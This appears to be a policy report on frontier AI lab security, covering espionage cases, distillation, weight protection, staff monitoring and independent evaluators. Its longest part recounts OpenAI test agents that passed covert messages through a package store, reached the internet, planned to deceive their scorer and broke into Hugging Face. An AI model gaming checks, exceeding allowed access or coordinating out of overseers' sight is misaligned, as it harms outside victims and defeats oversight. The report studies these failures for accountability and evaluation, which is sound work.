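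Stolen weights lose their value faster than stolen training methods. In July 2026 AISI put a leading open model four to seven months behind the closed ones at hacking. A thief who obtained a closed model's weights on the day of its release would therefore gain about that much time over waiting for an open model of similar ability. Stealing the weights before release would gain more time. A better training method would also improve the thief's next model, if the thief had the chips and engineers to use it.

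A watcher who only wants to assess a model, such as a state deciding whether to sabotage a rival's project, has less need for the weights. A copied test report may be enough, even before the model is released.

None of the four cases below involves a proven theft of model weights. They are a poor guide to how often such thefts happen, because prosecutors can charge only people who have been caught.

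### Linwei Ding and Google

Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said that he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. Reports of the number of files range from more than 500 to more than 1,000. The files described Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, so Ding had taken methods for training large models but not a finished model.

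During the same period a young Chinese company, Rongshu, offered Ding the job of chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, which proposed to develop systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also said that while Ding was in China, an intern used Ding's Google identity card to make it look as if Ding was at the office.

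In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). Under American law, stealing trade secrets requires only that the thief intend to benefit someone other than the owner, while economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

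On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned all seven espionage convictions. He wrote that the evidence could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The dates probably mattered, because Ding applied to a government-backed programme in Shanghai for attracting overseas experts only in late 2023, months after the uploads.

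The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, because he thought the range understated a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions don't require proof to a jury, so they don't restore the espionage verdict, and the case is no longer proven espionage for the Chinese state.

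### The recorder at OpenAI

Around 30 September 2026, an OpenAI employee found an audio recorder behind the television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company put a camera in the room, which filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, going in to check behind the television. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October.

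Prosecutors accuse Alfozan of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and he has pleaded not guilty. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, went further than the charge, saying that the aim was to capture sensitive communications about OpenAI's "superintelligence technology", according to Mint. Prosecutors don't explain in the complaint what Alfozan might have wanted to do with the recordings. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

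Prosecutors brought up the Saudi government when they argued against bail for Alfozan. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that he had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, and that a member of the royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI project there. The Saudi consulate offered to pay his whole bond. His lawyers gave innocent explanations for some of this, saying that he was about to begin parental leave and that immigration rules required his wife to leave the country.

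In November prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of OpenAI meetings and conversations from September. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* reports their claim that he uploaded some to Dropbox and used AI to make transcripts. If they are right, the recording went on for weeks before anyone noticed. He denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia.

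Prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that the Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI's headquarters had spied, worked for a foreign government or stolen trade secrets, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. They also said that he had trade-secret material on his computer, though an employee may have such material for legitimate reasons. On 24 November the judge said there was "no spy story" before him and ordered the engineer's release on a $1 million bond.

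In October, President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton has since said that the case affects national security. It may do so even without a foreign sponsor, because whoever made the recordings could have sold them later. For now, only contacts with Saudi officials connect the case to a state, and they show at most that Alfozan had a possible recipient for the recordings. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

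### Palantir and Nvidia

In November a grand jury indicted Igor D'iu, a Russian, on a charge of acting as an agent of Moscow against a technology and defence company in Silicon Valley. Court papers don't name the company, but a person familiar with the investigation told Reuters it was Palantir, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice charges Russian for targeting Palantir as foreign agent*. Palantir makes data-analysis software, which Ukraine has used in its war with Russia, but does not develop frontier models.

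The indictment describes surveillance of people more than theft of technology. Prosecutors allege that handlers recruited D'iu over Telegram and sent him to photograph employees' laptop screens in a café near the office. He also allegedly followed one woman's car for nearly 30 miles, until she called the police. D'iu told police that he had wanted to ask her on a date, according to Defence24's *Palantir targeted by Russian intelligence*. CBS News' *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm* reports that FBI agents later found a notebook with the addresses of ten employees. A source told Reuters that the attempt to get into the company's systems failed.

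No court has tested these charges. They matter for frontier developers mainly as an example of what a hostile service might do. According to the charges, the handlers sent a man with a rented car to a public café, where the company's guards and turnstiles couldn't protect its staff, rather than sending a trained officer or recruiting an employee.

*Druck für die NVIDIA-Aktie?*, an article on a German finance site, summarises a New York Times report that American agencies believed Alice Huang had gathered information for Beijing. She was then a manager at Megaspeed, a data-centre operator in Singapore, and had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The agencies worried that she could use this relationship to learn about Nvidia or Trump's China policy. The affair involves no criminal charge of spying, and the newspaper did not claim that Jensen Huang had knowingly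 passed on information. Nvidia said that Megaspeed had received only ordinary business information.

Nvidia's board opened an inquiry on 8 November and said it had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets had been compromised. A shareholder sued the next day, according to Qazinform's *Nvidia, CEO Huang sued over alleged ties to suspected Chinese spy*, and China called the spying allegations baseless. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of extramarital affairs. The Justice Department had not concluded by then whether Alice Huang was a Chinese agent, according to the Greek site sofokleous10.gr's *Πίσω από το σκάνδαλο Nvidia* (2026). The affair therefore does not prove Chinese espionage, but it illustrates why an intelligence service might value access to an executive who speaks regularly to the president, even if he has never seen a model's code.

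### Distillation through the public interface

A rival can also extract much of a model's ability without approaching anybody at the company. Distillation begins with a large set of questions. The distiller sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, discards the bad answers, and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the rest. If *x* is a question and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student to reduce

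loss = −[log *q*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *q*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *q*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

where *q* is the probability that the student gives to each token, given the question and the tokens before it. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. A developer that distils its own model can also use the probabilities of all the tokens the teacher did not choose. An outside customer usually sees only the chosen text, so each answer teaches the student less and the distiller needs more of them.

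Distillation is a common technique. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee that Google uses it to make its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models, and that academics often distil the large companies' models for research. The dispute is about competitors who distil models in bulk, using false accounts and violating the developer's terms.

A student model can learn whatever the teacher model's answers show, such as how to set out a proof or which tools to use in which order. It doesn't receive the teacher's weights, and it learns little about subjects the questions didn't cover. It may also lack the teacher's safeguards, because training data made up only of helpful answers contains no refusals. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, makes this argument about its Chinese competitors, according to Fox News.

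Distillation doesn't replace the rest of training either. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion distilled tokens would be less than a thousandth of that. Those tokens could still make a large difference, because developers use small, carefully chosen sets of examples late in training to teach a model to apply what it has already learned.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made an unusually detailed accusation, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI and listing the American models that each had allegedly used. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* lists 18 for Moonshot alone. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They said the companies spread requests over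 many accounts and went through resellers that hid where the requests came from. They also said some had tried to make models reveal reasoning that developers keep hidden, since a model learns more from answers that include the reasoning than from answers alone.

Such campaigns are hard to spot because each account can look ordinary. Anthropic earlier accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach. Only someone who compares the accounts would see the pattern, and if a distiller also uses other developers' models, each developer has only part of the evidence.

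MiniMax was evidently monitoring its American competitors too. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies claim that the company redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. These denials don't address the technical claims, but outsiders can't check those claims because the agencies have not published the underlying logs.

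Even if the campaigns took place as described, their effect is uncertain. An article in Just Security accepts the security argument for government action but cautions that outsiders can't easily measure how much ability a student model gained. That would require retraining the model without the distilled data and comparing the two versions, which only its developer could do.

The dates in the agencies' claims about DeepSeek are also hard to reconcile. According to SecureWorld's summary, the campaign contributed to the training of V3 and R1, and its targets included GPT-5 and Grok 4. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before either American model existed. GPT-5 and Grok 4 could have helped to train later updates of V3 and R1, but not the original versions that surprised Washington.

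One of the agencies' most quoted points is that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. But by their own account the campaign began only in late 2024, which weakens the point because it left little time for the campaign to contribute to the original V3. The figure may still be misleading for other reasons.

The dates make Moonshot's case more plausible, but they left little time. The agencies say it used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, to train Kimi K3, released in July. Data collected in those few weeks could have improved the last stage of training, but most of K3's general knowledge must have come from earlier work. Stopping distillation would therefore probably slow the Chinese companies without returning them to where they were in 2024.

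One of the agencies' proposed defences would also affect people who monitor models lawfully. The agencies advise developers to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them, but to inform legitimate researchers of any change. This works only if developers can tell distillers from researchers. An independent tester who sends thousands of difficult questions from an ordinary account looks much like a distiller, so may receive the worse answers and unknowingly publish a score that is too low.

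### How well developers protect their weights

RAND, an American research institute, set out five security levels for model weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It defined each level by the strongest attacker a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Strongest attacker the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
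| 3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

The last two levels differ in how much effort a state is willing to make. A developer might be safe from an agency that is stealing from hundreds of companies, yet lose its weights to the same agency once a minister has specifically asked for them. RAND thought reaching the fifth level would take years of work and probably government help.

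Developers don't publish independent ratings against this scale, so outsiders have to infer where they stand. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, it intended them to stop criminals and most employees, but not a state that singled it out or insiders with standing access to the systems that handle model weights. That corresponds to most of the third level. Anthropic's security may have improved since, and its competitors' security may be better or worse.

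The OpenAI case provides a small amount of newer evidence. The alleged culprit had no permission to enter the executive conference room, but cameras recorded him near it half a dozen times in September and nobody stopped him. The servers that hold model weights are harder to enter than a conference room, and OpenAI reported no sign that he had reached them. Still, a company that is slow to notice a recording device near its executives has probably not reached the fourth security level in every other area. The leading laboratories are most likely around the third.

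Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). They criticised the government as much as the companies. In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood told the House committee on China that the methods of theft were "inherently escalatory", and that their extreme forms would need substantial support from China's security services (Mahmood's written testimony). If he is right, the companies now face an opponent at the fourth level that could move to the fifth.

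Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI risks, found in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that American AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage and sabotage, that many of their components came from China, and that some laboratory staff thought their employers took security too lightly. The report rests largely on interviews with laboratory staff, data-centre specialists, and former intelligence and special forces personnel, who can know about weaknesses that no company would publish. But readers can't check unnamed sources' claims, and staff who are unhappy with security are more likely to give interviews than those who are content. The report is good evidence that insiders were worried in early 2025, but weaker evidence about security at any particular site, especially now.

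Renting a data centre from another company adds a risk that the developer can't remove by itself. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 from its competitor SpaceXAI, whose staff presumably still maintain the building. Anthropic can encrypt its weights in storage and in transit, and some chips can also protect data while they compute. But the landlord can still see how much electricity the tenant uses and when. A long, steady load may indicate a training run, so a competitor could learn about the tenant's plans without access to the weights. Where several companies share a site, as at Colossus 2, each also depends on the others' contractors. No public case shows that anyone has exploited these risks.

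### Watching the staff

Because a recruited employee can get past most technical defences, developers have begun to monitor their own staff. Constantin, summarising an investigation by the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

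Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. It also told the newspaper that it vets personnel, restricts access and monitors insider risk. In its filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares in November 2026, it wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It warned that competitors and state-backed actors could also pressure employees after they joined.

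Companies list even unlikely dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, and the warning about pressure on staff may be one of these. The statement about false identities is stronger evidence, because it describes something that has already happened and a company can face penalties for misleading investors. However, it includes no number and does not identify who the applicants worked for, and some people who apply under false names want only the salary.

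The known cases suggest that this surveillance identifies culprits better than it stops them. At OpenAI, an employee found the recorder, and the company then used video footage and its own AI models to work out who had planted it. The complaint also cites questions Alfozan had asked a workplace tool about meeting rooms and calendars. At Google, Ding copied files for almost a year, and his identity card records were false because an intern had been using the card. Dividing information into compartments might have helped more, since Ding could not have uploaded documents he had no permission to open.

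False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 5,000 employees, of whom five are spies, and that its monitoring flags 80 per cent of the spies and 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag four spies and about 50 innocent people. The company can tolerate this if each flag leads only to a quiet conversation, but if it dismisses everyone flagged, it will lose about a dozen innocent employees for every spy it catches.

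Those careers will probably belong disproportionately to foreign-born researchers. Investigators look for ties to other countries, and someone who grew up abroad has family, friends and former colleagues there. Ding and Alfozan were both lawful permanent residents of the United States, but so are many loyal engineers, and the American laboratories could hardly operate without them. A job offer from home, frequent flights and relatives in government service can all be innocent.

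In February 2022 the US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, after critics said it had cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent. The official who ended it did not accept that prosecutors had acted out of prejudice, but he agreed that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias. If AI companies' security programmes create the same perception, some good researchers will go elsewhere, perhaps to a Chinese competitor.

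Security measures against spies can also deter whistleblowers. The logs that would reveal an employee copying weights for a foreign service would also reveal one copying a safety report for a regulator. Dividing information into compartments makes it less likely that any one employee knows enough to recognise a danger, and one who does may stay quiet for fear of an investigation. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but staff would rather go unnoticed than rely on legal protection after a dismissal. Companies could reduce this deterrent by letting them contact a regulator through a channel that the internal-risk team can't read. A spy might try to misuse the channel, but it wouldn't need to allow transfers as large as a model's weights.

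A developer that fears imitators has reason to publish less about its training methods and to hide its models' reasoning, which leaves outsiders with less to study. Hiding the reasoning makes it harder to distil, but safety researchers use it to see whether a model has noticed a test or is planning to cheat. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning only because OpenAI gave it permission.

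## Independent evaluators working with AI companies

METR studied GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings. Most privileged access comes with similar conditions. Independent evaluators usually have no right to enter a company, so they accept the developer's terms to get evidence unavailable elsewhere.

### What each term lets an evaluator conclude

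An evaluator testing whether a model deceives its developer may catch a false statement by querying the model, but can't easily tell from queries alone whether it was a lie or a mistake. The model's raw reasoning may show which it was. Logs of the model's work inside the company show how it behaves outside tests, and staff can say whether anyone noticed a problem and what they did about it.

METR had unusually broad access in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents in which agents misbehaved across the major companies. An evaluator with access to only one company couldn't have known that the problem was so common.

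Other reviews rely mainly on documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such records let a reviewer judge whether the company's conclusion follows from its evidence, but they are less useful for finding something the company overlooked.

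The timing of access also matters. Evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do damage inside the company long before the public gets it. Apollo stands to gain from this argument because it wants to work as an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face attack supports the argument. The main model in that attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no pre-release test would have included it.

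An evaluator's right to publish affects what readers can infer from missing information. If a developer can block a report, outsiders who see no report can't tell whether the evaluator found no problems or the developer suppressed the findings. If the developer can only remove passages, and the evaluator may say whether the missing passages matter, readers at least know how far to trust the rest.

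### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an intruder had used a malicious dataset to run code on one of its machines, stolen credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its automated monitoring had caught the attack and that the attacker appeared to be a system of autonomous AI agents. Hugging Face didn't know which model the agents used.

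Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these actions partly from logs that an agent had left on an outside service.

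The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing the research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, with some safeguards switched off. The agents had no direct internet access but could install software through Artifactory, a package store inside OpenAI's network.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the warnings began two months earlier. In May, agents in training started using Artifactory to leave each other notes, one of which read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the end of the month an internal team had seen the notes and unauthorised internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which the staff on call traced to an ExploitGym run, but they decided they didn't need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline, closed the holes it had found and resumed the tests on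 7 July. The next day agents found a new way to exchange messages, and then a new way onto the internet.

When the attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. Two days later an alert about its own systems led it to investigate, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in and had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July.

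### What METR's investigators found

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared message board. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack. The prototype accounted for some 95 per cent of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol for most or all of the rest.

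The agents' reasoning also explains how a test led to a break-in. Each agent had to attack a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. For an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, the specified weakness couldn't be used in this way, so an honest agent was bound to fail. Within hours the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything. But they believed that the scoring program would also read their records and reject any flag obtained improperly.

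The agents therefore organised projects to deceive the scorer. Some looked for ways to alter their own records, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI wasn't running the check they were trying to defeat, so the agents could have handed in the calculated flags on the first evening.

In July OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. That was the accepted account until METR concluded that most were trying to learn how the scorer worked. Test designers could remove the first motive by keeping the answers off the internet, but the second would remain for as long as agents had impossible tasks and didn't know how their work would be marked.

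METR could reach some of these conclusions only because OpenAI gave it more access. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. METR couldn't use that sample to determine how many agents used the message board but stayed out of the attack. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen because the agent had contacted the board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It estimated that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

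OpenAI still set the period that METR could examine and agreed to only seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. METR couldn't ask whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. It also couldn't query the prototype, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers.

The amount of evidence was another problem. If the average transcript were 2 million tokens long, or about 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read each one and about 65 working years to read all 1,300 in METR's combined collection. METR therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had submitted malicious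 code under an innocent description. METR spot-checked the work and noticed no deliberate lies, but isn't confident it would have caught them.

### What an outsider could have established

The table shows who could have established each fact from evidence of their own, without waiting for somebody else to announce it.

| Fact | Member of the public | Hugging Face | OpenAI, or an evaluator with its records |
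|---|---|---|---|
| Automated agents had broken in | No | Yes | Yes |
| How they got into Hugging Face | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agents were OpenAI's | No | Probably, with more time | Yes |
| About 1,200 agents shared a message board | No | No | Yes |
| Why about 700 joined the attack | No | Only a guess from their actions | Largely, from their reasoning |
| OpenAI had missed warnings since May | No | No | Yes, but outside METR's remit |

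Hugging Face had the server name, so it could have identified OpenAI without OpenAI's help, but the motive was much harder to determine. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do (Fortune, 2026). That was a fair reading of the actions, but it fits either account of why the agents were there.

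An outside analyst with an ordinary account could have tested GPT-5.6 Sol all summer without learning about the attack, because most of the agents ran on a model the public never had access to. The victim's logs were a far better source of information about it. The warnings in May and June are public only because OpenAI chose to publish them. An evaluator bound by METR's terms could not have investigated those warnings.

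### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let in embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same. Both companies later signed the White House Accord, which includes a pledge to use an external auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six team members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Excluding the architecture could matter if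 a new design made a model's reasoning harder to read, because METR might see the effect without being able to find the cause.

Anthropic can demand narrow redactions to METR's findings but can't veto them, and METR can publicly object to the redactions. Few other evaluators have such good terms. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, so METR probably got its terms partly through hard bargaining.

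OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main terms. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to date. The other two are Transluce and Goodfire, whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

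Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, and the terms support his view. OpenAI grants access based on what it decides each assessment needs, whereas an employee can follow an unexpected lead. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for a weekend, and that no log of this survives. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the assessment's conclusions, but couldn't report what the engineer had said.

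Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Colleagues who believe Balesni and Korbak will say less to Apollo. That same month METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help if employees trusted that the interviews would stay private.

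All these arrangements are voluntary. Illinois requires large developers to undergo audits, while California's SB 53 requires them only to state how far outside evaluators were involved. The value of a mandatory audit still depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. An auditor who reads only policies and minutes might find that a company had followed its safety plan, and never learn that its AI agents were writing to each other.

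### Goodwill, money and staff

The case for independent evaluators rests largely on the Hugging Face investigation. METR had already spent months studying how agents misbehave. It was on OpenAI's premises nine days after the company identified its agents, and it published its findings four weeks later. Few public bodies could have recruited the necessary experts that quickly, and an intelligence agency might have kept the findings secret.

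The most serious objection is that the developer can stop inviting an evaluator it dislikes. METR concedes that concern about discouraging companies from admitting investigators in future influenced some of its judgment calls when it drafted the report and negotiated redactions. It stands by its substantive conclusions. Many of these embarrass OpenAI, which is a good reason to believe them. There is more reason for caution about the report's tone and what it leaves out.

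Publication rights like those METR has at Anthropic reduce this dependence but don't end it, because a company can honour them and still not renew the arrangement. Even a permanent evaluator might change little if its findings carry little weight in the company's decisions, a risk that Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns about.

Money creates a similar dependence. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against significant commercial ties of this kind. Companies also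 pay the accountants who audit their books, but accountants answer to regulators and can lose their licences, while AI evaluators have no comparable professional oversight. A fund that all developers paid into would be safer, since no single company could punish a critic by withholding its money.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents.

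A small team can learn a good deal from a random sample of agent runs, although Krell is right if auditing means reading everything. If 1 per cent of runs contained serious misbehaviour, the chance of finding none in 300 randomly chosen runs would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. A clean sample of 300 is therefore fairly strong evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. But among 50,000 runs, a rate just below 1 per cent could still mean almost 500 with serious misbehaviour, and a break-in can start with a single agent. Six people can find a common fault by sampling, provided they choose the sample themselves, but they need automated monitoring to find a rare one.

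### When the test does the damage

An evaluator who wants to measure the worst case has to create something close to it. The Hugging Face attack came out of a safety test in which OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it removed safeguards, gave the models tools and told them to hack.

Running a test many times adds to the danger. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If each of 20,000 agents had an independent chance of only 1 in 10,000 of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed would be

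1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 86%.

(The figures are only for illustration.) The message board made matters worse because one agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has had accidents in testing. It has disclosed that Claude models got onto the open internet from supposedly sealed cyber tests and entered the real systems of outside organisations, and METR is investigating those cases too, according to Tom's Guide. Handing a test to a specialist firm or a government institute doesn't make it safe. Irregular, the private firm that assessed GPT-6 Astra, was involved in harmful tests in cases concerning Meta and Google, and tests that Britain's AISI ran with live internet access in July 2026 also did harm.

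Cutting every connection to the outside would prevent most such accidents, but it would also make the results somewhat less reliable. Real attackers have the internet, so a model without it may seem weaker than it is. A model can also more easily recognise a sealed network as a test. The usual compromise is a narrow, supervised connection. OpenAI used Artifactory for this, and the agents used it both to exchange messages and to get out. After the attack OpenAI blocked outbound traffic from its research environment, removed Artifactory from it and put each workload in a stronger sandbox.

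Giving evaluators access creates a smaller risk, because more people can then use a version of the model without its usual safeguards. METR used its version of GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's servers, so the weights never left the company. A spy who stole an evaluator's password might still be able to use the model until OpenAI cut off the account. Hosting the model also lets the developer record every question the evaluator asks, which is awkward when the evaluator is checking whether the developer has missed something.

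## How intelligence agencies gained influence over access and release

An evaluator such as METR can publish its finding that a model has a dangerous ability, if its agreement with the developer allows, while an intelligence agency can take the same finding to a ministry that controls exports, signs contracts or prosecutes companies. The US government used several of these powers on AI developers in 2026. The intelligence agencies gained little new legal authority, so they exert most of their influence through other parts of the government.

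### From a finding to a restriction

A government can influence who gets a model in six main ways, most of which work better the more it knows about the model.

| Route | How it works | What the state gains |
|---|---|---|
| Advance testing | Officials examine a model before other outsiders have it | Information, plus a delay if the developer agrees to wait |
| Advice | An agency's finding persuades a body with legal powers to act | Leverage |
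| Purchasing | A large customer sets conditions or stops buying | Leverage |
| Export rules | A ministry requires a licence for foreign users | A veto over foreign access, and sometimes in practice over all access |
| Secrecy | Officials decide who else learns of a finding | Leverage over those who want to know |
| Emergency orders | The president compels a company under defence or emergency law | Possibly a veto, but the law is untested on a model's release |

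Suppose NSA testers find that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks. The finding alone doesn't stop the developer from releasing the model. But if the NSA uses it to persuade the Commerce Department to require a licence for foreign users, that requirement can keep the model from every customer abroad. If officials also keep the finding secret, hospitals can't judge whether the restriction was reasonable or prepare for an open model with the same ability.

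An emergency order would most likely rest on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private production for national defence. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) mentions the Act as a way to force companies to hand over models for review. It is less clear that the Act could stop a company from releasing a product, since it was written to make companies produce things.

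### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

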